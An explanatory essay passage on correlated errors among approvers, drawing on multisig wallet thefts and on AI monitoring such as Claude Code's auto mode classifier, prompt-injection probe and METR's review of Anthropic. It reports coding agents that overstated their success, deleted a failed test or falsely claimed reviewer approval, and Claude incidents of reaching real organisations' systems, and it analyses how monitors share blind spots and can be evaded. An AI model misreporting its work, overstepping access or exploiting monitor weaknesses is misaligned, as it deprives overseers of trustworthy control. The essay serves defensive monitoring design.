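The cut is a count, so it doesn't measure how likely a failure is. It treats a bank's core database and an employee's laptop alike, although the database is much harder to corrupt. It also assumes that everyone a fault reaches will fail, but in the earlier phishing example, one message reached all five approvers and each had only a 30% chance of falling for it.

He and Yu tested their idea in a simulation where an unsafe action needed approval from two of three reviewers. When three different models read the same corrupted evidence, the group approved the action 96.8% of the time, compared with 97.3% for three copies of one model. When the three copies read separate sources and only one source was corrupted, the rate fell to 6.7%. However, the researchers programmed the reviewers to make these mistakes, so the results only show what follows from their assumptions.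 They also left faults common to one model family out of this comparison. If they had included such a fault, it alone would have been enough to get the action approved by the three copies, even with separate sources.

The column for training origin is the hardest to fill in, since companies rarely publish everything their models learned from, but it is worth the effort. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often if they shared a base architecture, after accounting for company, size and accuracy. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that inferred differences in how models were produced also help predict which ones fail together.

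But the characteristics that Kim and colleagues recorded explained only a third to three-fifths of the variation between pairs. Two monitors with different entries in every column may still make the same mistakes, and the only way to find out is to compare their errors.

### Comparing errors on cases with known answers

Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts is a good example because its classifier and its human testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic reports how many commands each blocked in total, and that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked six. It did not publish a table of the results, but subtraction gives the number of commands that both blocked and the number that neither blocked.

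| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the errors had been independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 116 × 910 ÷ 1,053, or about 100. The actual number was 110, so most of the joint misses came from the testers' high miss rate, and only about ten from the tendency to miss the same commands.

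Statisticians call this a fourfold table, and several common measures of dependence come from its four inner cells.

| Measure | Calculation | Value here | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-fault rate | Joint misses as a share of all cases | 10.4% | Risk under a veto |
| Conditional catch rate | Share of the classifier's misses that testers caught | 5.2% | Value of adding the tester as a veto |
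| Phi coefficient | Correlation between the two records of misses | 0.086 | Votes and averages |
| Goel and colleagues' similarity measure | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of what was possible | 0.024 | Comparing models that choose among several answers |
| Disagreement rate | Cases that exactly one of them missed | 76.5% | Little on its own |

The phi of 0.086 between the classifier and the testers is low partly because their miss rates differ so much. One missed 11% of the commands and the other 86%, and with rates that far apart phi cannot exceed about 0.14. Their phi was therefore about 62% of its maximum. Gorbett and colleagues recommend dividing phi by its maximum for this reason. On that measure, the model probes they studied averaged 36% or 48%, depending on the type of probe.

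The conditional catch rate, here the share of the classifier's misses that testers caught, was only 5.2% (six of 116), compared with 13.6% for all dangerous commands. At the overall rate, testers would have caught about 16 of those misses. With so few cases, the true conditional rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but chance alone would produce such a strong association between the testers' misses and the classifier's less than 1% of the time.

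The rate depends on which approver's misses it is calculated from. The classifier caught 88% of the commands that testers had approved, close to its overall rate of 89%. Testers approved nearly everything, so the commands they missed were much like the full set. The classifier's 116 misses were more unusual and probably included many commands that did not look dangerous to anyone. A company that already relies on one approver should therefore calculate the rate from that approver's misses.

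Each tester saw only one planted command, so the table describes an average tester paired with the classifier and cannot show whether some testers would complement the classifier better than others. The table also leaves out harmless commands, so it cannot show how often the pair would delay ordinary work.

Approvers' errors on harmful and harmless requests need separate tables. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that some pairs of models' errors were more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, especially on questions of fact and truthfulness. Since most real requests are harmless, a single table for all requests would mainly describe false alarms.

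Approvers can make the same errors because the cases are difficult or because the approvers have something else in common. A shuffling test helps to separate these causes. Kohli sorted items by difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them, and then shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the judges. The average correlation between judges' errors (phi) fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty explained little of it. However, the test depends on how well difficulty is measured, and items that people disagree about are not always hard for models.

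### Choosing a measure to fit the rule

When any approver can veto an action, the relevant measure is the share of harmful cases that all the approvers miss. For two approvers, this is called the double-fault rate. In Anthropic's test, the classifier alone missed 11.0% of harmful cases, and the classifier and human both missed 10.4%, so a human veto would have lowered the miss rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

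With three or more approvers, the company has to count the cases that all of them miss, because comparing approvers in pairs is not enough. Chen proves this for three approvers by showing that the rate at which all three fail can vary even when each approver's error rate and each pair's joint error rate are fixed.

Suppose three approvers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and each pair jointly misses 5%. Phi is then 0.44 for every pair in every column of the table.

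| Rule | Shared misses always involve all three | Shared misses never involve all three |
|---|---|---|
| One approver alone | 10% get through | 10% get through |
| Majority (2-of-3) | 5% get through | 15% get through |
| Veto (3-of-3) | 5% get through | None get through |

The group in the last column stops every bad request when any one approver can veto, but it does worse than a single approver under majority voting. Whenever a bad request is missed, exactly two of the three approvers miss it, so they outvote the third under majority voting, while under a veto rule the third can still block the request.

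An exact formula lies behind the majority row. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, sets out an identity which implies that a majority of three is wrong in a share of cases equal to

3D − 2F

where D is the average double-fault rate of the three pairs and F is the share of cases that all three get wrong. For larger groups, phi becomes more useful because it gives the effective number of approvers.

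Disagreement between approvers is an unreliable measure of their independence because it can result from one approver's mistakes. Anthropic's classifier and testers disagreed on 76.5% of the commands, but in 800 of those 806 cases the tester had missed the danger. Kim found a similar problem with a measure that counts every question that at least one of two models got wrong. Across three benchmarks, its rank correlation with the models' average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99, so anyone who used it to choose the most diverse group would mostly be choosing the least accurate models.

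Even real differences between models may not improve a majority vote. Kim formed all 4,060 groups of three from 30 models that had answered the same questions. In every group, at least one member correctly answered a question that the best member got wrong, but the majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of the groups. On the two other benchmarks, it did so in 5% and 0.6% of the groups. A veto would make more use of such differences, because one approver who sees the problem is enough to block approval.

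The similarity measure from Goel and colleagues suits judges that choose among several answers. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of yes-or-no questions, so raw agreement makes accurate judges look more alike than they are. The measure corrects for this. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers count as similar. It does not count two different wrong answers as agreement, which matters when models vote on an answer, because models that make different mistakes split their votes among the wrong answers.

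For yes-or-no verdicts, these refinements disappear and the measure becomes an older one called error consistency. In Anthropic's test, error consistency was 0.024, mostly because the two miss rates were so far apart that it could not exceed 0.038. An operator who relied on this figure alone could conclude that the classifier's and the testers' errors were almost unrelated.

### Testing through the shared channel

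Tests with labelled cases measure how approvers judge the information they receive, usually on the assumption that it is true. If a company had emailed its wallet's signers a list of suspicious transactions, they might all have assessed the list correctly and still have trusted a page that displayed false details the next day. A test can reveal that weakness only if it is run through the page the signers use to approve transactions.

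What a seeded test can reveal therefore depends on where the false or harmful content enters.

| Where the planted content enters | What the test can reveal | Theft with this weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The text that the approver reads | Whether approvers recognise a harmful request | None of the display attacks, because the text looked harmless |
| The message for signing, behind a harmless display | Whether anyone compares the message with the display | Bybit, Radiant Capital |
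| One data source | Whether approvers consult another source | KelpDAO |
| One data source while another is offline | Whether a fallback rule removes the comparison | KelpDAO |

Anthropic's experiment belongs in the top row. Changing only the text of a prompt is a safe and realistic way to measure attention, because testers saw the planted command in the same place as any other. But the prompt accurately described a dangerous command, so the results don't measure how testers would have responded to a dangerous command described as harmless.

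He and Yu have published a set of 120 tasks for testing reviewers with corrupted evidence. In one task, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database that is still in use. One monitoring service falsely reports no activity, while network records and the database's own status show that it is in use. Each accurate source contains enough information to reject the request, so a lack of information alone does not explain a wrong approval.

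The tasks come with four arrangements of three reviewers, which use either one model or three and have the reviewers read either the same false source or three separate sources. Comparing the arrangements would show how much protection comes from different models and how much from different evidence. The 120 tasks include 40 safe requests to detect reviewers who reject everything. He and Yu have not reported results from real models, so it is unclear whether separate evidence would have the large advantage it had in their simulation.

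Seeded tests on a multisig wallet need extra care, because a signature on a harmful transaction is valid even if the request was a test. An attacker could keep the signature and use it later, as happened at WazirX. A safer test would use a separate wallet that holds no money, with the same signers, devices and approval page.

The company should also collect every approver's verdict before anyone sees the others' answers. A wallet with a threshold of three normally stops at the third signature, so its ordinary records don't show what the other owners would have done. In an AI approval chain where a person sees only the actions that a monitor has let through, the records show how many of the monitor's misses the person catches, but not what the person would have done with the actions the monitor blocked. The company can calculate the conditional catch rate from those records, but not phi.

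A passed test doesn't prove that the shared channel is working correctly. The altered code at Safe targeted particular wallets, so a planted request from a test wallet would have gone through normally while the attack was in place. Similarly, LayerZero's monitoring tools received correct data from the poisoned nodes. Seeded tests can show how approvers respond to a false display, but detecting a false display in live use requires comparing each real request with a separate source.

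### How many tests are enough

Suppose a company plants 100 bad requests and at least one approver catches each of them. This doesn't show that the joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no joint misses in 100 tests.

The general form of this calculation is the rule of three. If each test has a probability p of producing a joint miss, the chance of none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for medical treatments. If none of n patients suffered a particular harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. The rule works for samples larger than about 30. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

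A company would therefore need 300 clean tests to support a claim that the joint miss rate is below 1%, and 30,000 to support a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. The 3-of-5 wallet in the earlier example was supposed to fail once in 100,000 years, which no practical number of planted requests could confirm. Tests can show that approvers regularly miss the same things, but the company has to use the map to find rare shared causes.

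The upper limit can also look alarming simply because the sample is small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of side effects that nobody has observed. An upper limit of 10% on the joint miss rate after 30 clean tests means that the company has little evidence, not that its approvers are bad.

Estimating the conditional catch rate takes even more tests, because only the requests that the existing approver misses count. If a monitor misses 5% of planted requests, 1,000 tests yield about 50 misses. Even if a human reviewer catches all 50, the company can claim only that the reviewer misses at most about 6% of what gets past the monitor.

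These limits apply only to requests like those in the test. Three hundred copies of the same forged invoice are closer to one test than to 300, and catching forged invoices is weak evidence that approvers will catch altered bank details. The company should test for every kind of harm it worries about and spread the tests through the working day, since Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

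### Errors that every approver shares

Tracking how often approvers disagree on ordinary requests would take much less work than planting requests, but it would miss any error that they all make. Disagreement can still reveal individual errors, because when two approvers give opposite answers, one of them must be wrong.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for AI judges that give numerical scores. They treat each score as the true quality of the work plus the judge's error. Suppose three judges each give a program 8 out of 10. The program may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all three judges overrated it by five points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from the scores alone can distinguish them, however many judges there are.

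The company therefore needs an anchor, meaning evidence of the truth from outside the group. For a bridge, this could be the other blockchain's records, read through an honest node. For a payment, it could be a phone call to the supplier. A seeded test has a built-in anchor because the tester knows the planted request is bad, but it covers only the kinds of harm the tester has thought of.

Random errors in the anchor make a panel of judges look less independent than it is. Suppose a company checks its judges against a stronger model, and that model scores one item two points too low. Every judge will then appear to score that item two points too high. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the anchor look exactly like an error common to all the judges.

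One proposed method compares each judge's verdicts with two anchors, which are separate references for the correct verdict. The company calculates each judge's apparent errors against each anchor, then measures how the two sets of errors vary together. Mistakes that belong to only one anchor average out, leaving the judges' own shared error. This requires the anchors' mistakes to be unrelated to each other and to the judges' mistakes, so an exact automatic check paired with an unrelated model would be a better choice than two similar models.

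If the anchor shares the judges' blind spots, the panel looks more independent than it is. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives a method for estimating how strongly the anchor's errors correlate with the judges', using at least two judges and two anchors. The method assumes a simple model of how judges err, so the paper includes a preliminary test of whether a panel fits that model. Sunkavalli tested one panel of human raters and one of AI judges from six providers, and both failed. So far, the method has worked only on simulated data.

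Sunkavalli also notes that the paper's tests cannot detect an error caused by instructions that every judge follows, because comparisons within the panel will not separate that error from the rest. Sunkavalli therefore advises against using the estimator on panels with shared instructions. This rules out many practical systems, since companies that run several monitors often give them all the same instructions.

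### A lower bound without labels

Logical contradictions can provide some outside evidence even when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of opposite claims, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this on the same pair, they must share an error.

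The share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is a lower bound on the rate at which both accept a false claim. In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check proves a shared error rate of at least 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. The check misses the other four pairs because the models' answers there look the same as two correct answers.

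The share of shared errors that the check finds depends heavily on the models. Using the models' own answers, it found 71% to 98%. But the models tended to answer yes too often, and after the researchers corrected for this, the range fell to between 30% and 78%. Using probes, which the researchers had trained on both claims of each pair, the check found only 5% to 39% for three of the four sets of claims.

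Gorbett and colleagues note that a model trained to be consistent will rarely contradict itself, so its lower bound will be close to zero however many errors it shares. A low result is therefore not evidence of independence. The check also requires pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, and a badly written pair could cause a false alarm.

A company could try the method on its monitors by asking in one session whether a command deletes customer data and in another whether it leaves all customer data in place. If two monitors both answered yes to both questions, that would prove they share a weakness. But the check would not have helped at Bybit, because the false page was consistent, and signers who relied on it would have given consistent answers to any pair of questions about the payment.

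### What past errors cannot predict

All these comparisons describe how approvers did on a particular set of requests, but someone who wants a harmful action approved will not pick requests at random. Even someone with no special insight is more likely to succeed by trying repeatedly. If 1% of harmful requests get past both approvers, a person who can make 100 attempts without consequences has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming the outcomes are independent.

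Afrin and Shihab study systems that generate many candidate answers and keep the one that a panel of judges rates highest. That answer may be the best, or it may be the one that the judges overrate most. Averaging the judges' scores cancels many of their separate errors but not the errors they share, so answers that benefit from shared errors tend to win. Under the paper's assumptions, the upper limit on how far the winning score can overstate the answer's quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from ten candidates to 1,000 raises that limit by about 73%.

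That slow growth is reassuring only while the calculation's assumptions hold. The judges' errors must stay within the range measured beforehand, even after the system has seen earlier scores and adjusted its next attempts. An adversary would look for the kind of request that pushes the errors outside that range, and a measured phi does not cover requests that nobody has tried.

The approvers change too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On separate attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The company has to repeat the comparison of shared errors after each such update, because the earlier table describes a monitor that is no longer in use.

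## What the breaches imply for AI monitoring, and how to separate approvers

An AI approval chain can contain the same kinds of shared parts as the systems that attackers robbed.

| Shared part | In the thefts | In an AI approval chain |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The altered web page at Bybit | A transcript or summary that the agent wrote |
| Operator | Sky Mavis, which could produce five of Ronin's nine signatures | One company that trains the agent, runs the monitors and employs the reviewers |
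| Data | The poisoned nodes behind KelpDAO's bridge | Logs and tool outputs that every monitor reads |

An agent's account of its own work can be false without any tampering. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to grade 8,600 real coding sessions. The model found that the agent had severely oversold its success in 1.8% of the sessions from a public collection. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The rate of severe overselling was only 0.1% in sessions from Transluce, Zhang's organisation, so it probably depends on who uses the agent and for what.

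A wallet contract ignores any claimed approval that lacks a valid signature. An approval chain that relies on the agent's own account of a review lacks this protection, so the reviewer's system should record the verdict itself. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and the systems that record and display them as security-critical. Rein adds that current agents still seem fairly bad at concealing misbehaviour.

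*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term singular governance for a system in which one organisation governs every agent. Such an organisation can stop or replace any part of the system, but its mistakes can also affect every part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found the missing set while assembling files for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

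Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed and found no other case as severe. That result is only as reliable as Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude.

The same incidents show the danger of a monitor relying on the same data as the model it monitors. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A monitor that relied on those instructions could have mistaken an attack on a real company for an exercise. Checking network records could have corrected that mistake.

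### Where the comparison breaks

Counting how many approvers an attacker controls works better for wallets than for monitors. A stolen key works every time, whereas a monitor makes errors at some rate and may catch a second attempt after missing the first. The monitor's operator can also usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms.

The thieves were also outsiders who had to find a way to reach the approvers. An AI agent may share its monitor's blind spots from the start, because both can be versions of the same model. Test cases written by people might not reveal these shared blind spots. A company can add the agent as a row in its dependency map and test its monitors on mistakes the agent has made.

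Many harmful actions by agents do not resemble theft. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four causes of harmful actions: the agent goes further than the user wanted, it misjudges what an action will affect, planted instructions hijack it, or it pursues a goal of its own. In the first two cases nobody is trying to evade the monitoring, so average miss rates are more informative than they would be against a thief. The last two are closer to the wallet thefts.

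Stolen cryptocurrency is rarely recovered, but many of an AI agent's mistakes can be undone. In auto mode, Claude Code edits files inside a project without a check, because developers can review the edits through version control.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is the setting in which a classifier replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. It handles a proposed action as follows.

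1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project and actions that the user's narrower rules allow.
2. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. A fast first stage answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons in text before it decides.
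4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user.

A separate probe scans content from files, web pages and commands before the agent receives it. If the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the prose so that it could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results mainly because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Bybit's signers had no such separation, because they reviewed the payment on the same page that misled them.

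The classifier lets an action go ahead if either of its two stages allows it, so it works as a 1-of-2 rule rather than requiring two approvals. This reduces false alarms but increases misses. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the first stage missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%. By these figures, of the actions the first stage flags, the second releases about 95% of the harmless ones and about 11% of the dangerous ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

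Withholding information from the classifier also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search or invented it. However, Anthropic reports that versions which also received the agent's prose and results did worse on the test of overreaching actions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly requested.

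After Apollo Research's tests, Anthropic restored some context by giving the classifier facts such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic says this context is the main reason the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The added facts describe the repository itself, so the classifier can use them without relying on the agent's account.

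In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. A second classifier with the same instructions and messages would probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Whether the two layers compound

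Anthropic says the protections from the probe and the classifier compound. To succeed, planted text must get past the probe and then lead the agent to an action that the classifier labels as safe and in line with the user's wishes.

A dependency map supports this claim. The planted text reaches the probe and the agent but not the classifier, so one deceptive page cannot directly influence both the probe and the classifier. But the probe cannot veto an action. It only adds a warning, and the agent may still follow the planted instructions. The layers also compound only against planted text. When an agent misreads a vague request, the incoming content may contain nothing for the probe to detect, which leaves the classifier as the only check.

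Neither of Anthropic's articles on auto mode gives the joint miss rate of the two layers, or the separate rates needed to judge it. The closest evidence comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. With permission checks switched off, 0.09% succeeded on average. If each model faced 720 attempts, that was about two successes in 2,160, so the models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode and left it almost nothing to catch. Repeated runs of one scenario are also not independent tests. If the auto mode result is counted as 72 tests with no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%.

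The evaluation gives better evidence about a competing product. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when it ran without restrictions in Codex, and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review, in which a reviewer agent replaces the human approver. So the checks stopped roughly 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The two modes may differ in more than the reviewer, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version. Still, the comparison suggests that a second model can catch many harmful actions that the first one proposes, even when the same company makes both.

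### METR's review of Anthropic

A company can also ask outsiders to check its whole approval chain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intend, and judged it low. The report covers the company's internal monitors, code reviews and blocking classifiers, and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

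METR published its own review on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

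These doubts matter to anyone relying on approval chains. If the risk is low mainly because current models have limited capabilities, it will rise as models improve unless monitoring improves too.

METR formed its own judgment but relied on Anthropic's data. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so an omission there could have misled them as well. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the process.

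For a later review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. For METR's November publications, Anthropic had a narrower right to redact than before, covering only non-public information, but this time it used that right. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to trust its interpretation of evidence they cannot see.

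Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is a good one, since METR assessed July's models in the autumn and its consent was therefore not a condition of using them. The social ties are a better reason to discount METR's agreement with Anthropic than to discount its criticism, because friendship is more likely to produce false reassurance than false doubt. The outside check had already proved useful in August, when preparing files for METR exposed the gap in Anthropic's own search.

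### Separate displays and data

To replace a shared display, a wallet owner needs a separate device that works out what a transaction will do and describes it in plain words. At Bybit, such a device could have warned that the transaction would replace the wallet's rules. The thefts show that unreadable screens are dangerous, but they don't show how many signers would read a clear one. Anthropic's testers could read the dangerous commands in their prompts and still approved 86% of them. Clear signing also costs money, because someone has to write and maintain a description for each kind of transaction. An error in a description could mislead signers on every device that uses it.

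In guidance from OpenZeppelin, Lewellen recommends that security council members keep their keys on hardware wallets and use those keys only for council work. This is cheap and reduces the chance that malware from unrelated activity reaches a signer, but it does not make transactions easier to understand.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a separate device is software outside the agent's control that shows the reviewer the exact command, the changed files or the contents of the shopping cart. Auto mode did better without the agent's prose, which offers some support for this approach, though the test was small. However, the reviewer loses the agent's explanation, which is often accurate and saves time.

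The KelpDAO theft supports using separate data paths, since the attackers had to silence the outside provider before their forged data could work. An AI company could have one monitor read the agent's transcript and another read network records that the agent cannot write to. The company would then have to secure a second logging system. It would also have to hold risky actions whenever either source is unavailable, because otherwise an outage would leave it relying on a single source.

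### Approvers from different organisations

Some blockchain projects already have to meet a public standard for separating approvers. L2BEAT rates rollups, blockchains that process transactions separately and post the results to Ethereum. A rollup's bridge holds its users' money, and many rollups let a multisig group called a security council change the code in an emergency.

L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* runs from Stage 0 to Stage 2. For Stage 1, a council needs at least eight members and a threshold of 75%. Members should be diverse, possibly from different companies and jurisdictions, and the project should publish their names or pseudonyms. L2BEAT counts all addresses that belong to one entity as one, then works out how few entities could reach the threshold. Suppose six of eight keys must sign, one company holds four, and four other organisations hold one each. Three organisations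 are then enough, although the rule appears to require six.

Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* reports a further condition that at least 26% of members must be independent of the project's core team. The figure follows from the signing threshold. In a council of eight that requires six signatures, 26% means three outsiders, which leaves the core team with at most five seats, too few to approve anything alone.

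At the time of the Bankless article, only eight of the 136 projects that L2BEAT had reviewed had reached Stage 1. Counting council members can also miss who has influence over them. L2BEAT's *Security councils in practice* notes that the team behind the rollup Taiko chose all nine members of its council, which includes employees of Taiko Labs. L2BEAT also warns that its stages rate decentralisation, not security. The published criteria cover who holds the keys but not which screens or data the holders use, so eight members from eight countries could all sign through the same compromised web page.

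A council is harder to convene when its members come from more organisations. ENS, which runs a naming system on Ethereum, says a higher threshold reduces the risk of malicious activity but makes coordination harder. It also says members must keep their signing equipment within reach for emergencies. Optimism, another rollup, has a mechanism for removing inactive members while keeping the threshold at 75%.

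A high threshold can reduce safety when the approvers' job is to intervene. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes an arrangement at Optimism in which ten of 13 council members could reverse a false record of the rollup's balances within seven days. To steal the money, the Optimism Foundation would have had to post a false record and bribe four members to do nothing, whereas under a 13-of-13 rule it would have needed to bribe only one. By the same reasoning, an AI company should require several approvers to agree before an agent takes a dangerous action, but let any one of them stop it.

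An AI developer could separate approvers by organisation by buying a monitor from another developer or sending some decisions to outside reviewers. Gorbett and colleagues found only weak evidence that using a different model family helps, but a separate company also has its own staff, logins and logs. The drawback is less confidentiality, because an outside approver has to see the agent's work. Anthropic's redactions suggest how reluctant a developer may be to share that information.

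### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

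"Separately" means that there must be two verifications, but the article does not require them to be independent. The two people need not have different employers, evidence or displays, and the second may know the first one's answer. Recital 73 of the Act allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the same recital, an automatic record of their verifications in the system's logs may be enough.

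Two officers could therefore comply by comparing the same blurred image with the same database photograph, one after the other. If the match is a lookalike, both would find the mistake hard to spot. An organisation that wanted more protection could hide the first officer's verdict from the second and give the second other evidence, such as where the person was at the time.

### Earlier votes, old approvals and delays

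Hiding earlier votes is easy in software, and the experiments by Frey and van de Rijt support doing so. The main drawback is extra work. In auto mode, the first stage clears more than 90% of harmless actions, so the slower stage runs on only a small share. If both stages judged every action separately, the slower one would have about 12 times as much work.

Expiry dates on approvals protect against attackers who collect them in advance, as they did at Drift, though signers who miss the deadline have to review and sign again. Authority can also expire, as at ENS, where anyone may remove the security council's role two years after it was granted.

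Old approvals are also a problem for AI agents. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes treated a user's approval of one action as consent to a similar one later. Standing permissions are even broader. Anthropic reported that 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had nearly equivalent rules. Auto mode suspends these rules while it is on. A stricter system would tie each approval to one exact command and cancel the approval if the command or the files it affects changed.

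A delay gives other people time to object. For a Stage 1 rating, L2BEAT requires at least seven days' notice of any upgrade that comes from outside the security council, so that users can withdraw their money first. Stage 2 requires 30 days for unwanted upgrades, with an exception for bugs that the blockchain can detect. Without that exception, a known flaw would stay open to attackers until the repair took effect.

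Five of Taiko's nine council members can approve an ordinary upgrade, which token holders may veto during a delay. Seven can make an emergency change immediately, so an attacker with seven signatures can avoid the delay.

The people who can object also have to be different from those who approved. Suppose a project has one council of 12, in which any seven members can start a delayed upgrade and any nine can cancel it. If seven members back a harmful upgrade, the other five cannot cancel it, however long the delay lasts.

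An AI company could, for example, delay permanently deleting data while slower monitors or people review the agent's work. This would be impractical for steps the agent needs to finish before it can continue.

### Limits that need no judgment

A hard limit works even when every approver has made the same mistake. KelpDAO's bridge could have capped the amount it released each day, whatever its verifier had signed. In one session at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of running programs. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt, but a fixed limit on how many pods one command can affect would not have depended on the classifier's judgment.

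Auto mode's limit of 20 blocks per session is another example. It limits how many times a hijacked or overeager agent can retry, and nobody has to decide which attempts are dangerous. Anthropic's "hard denies" are less absolute than the name suggests. The classifier should never approve sending secrets or private code outside, even if the user asks, but it still has to recognise that a command would do so.

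Hard limits also stop legitimate but unusual work, such as a very large transfer or a planned shutdown. Sandboxing, for example, confines an agent to a closed-off part of the computer. Anthropic describes it as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs its own settings and network access breaks the isolation. Limits are therefore most practical for actions that are rarely needed and hard to reverse. Approvers can have limits too. At Stage 2, L2BEAT allows a security council to act only on errors that the blockchain can detect.

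### The price of more vetoes

Every monitor with a veto adds false alarms. If five monitors each wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. The table uses auto mode's miss rate of 17% for each monitor. In the last column, 5% of harmful actions get past every monitor because of a shared cause, and the other misses are independent.

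| Rule | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions let through if all misses are independent | Harmful actions let through if 5% fool every monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.4% | 17% | 17% |
| Two monitors, either can block | 0.8% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| Three monitors, any one can block | 1.2% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Five monitors, any one can block | 2.0% | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| Five monitors, two must object | 0.02% | 0.4% | 5.1% |

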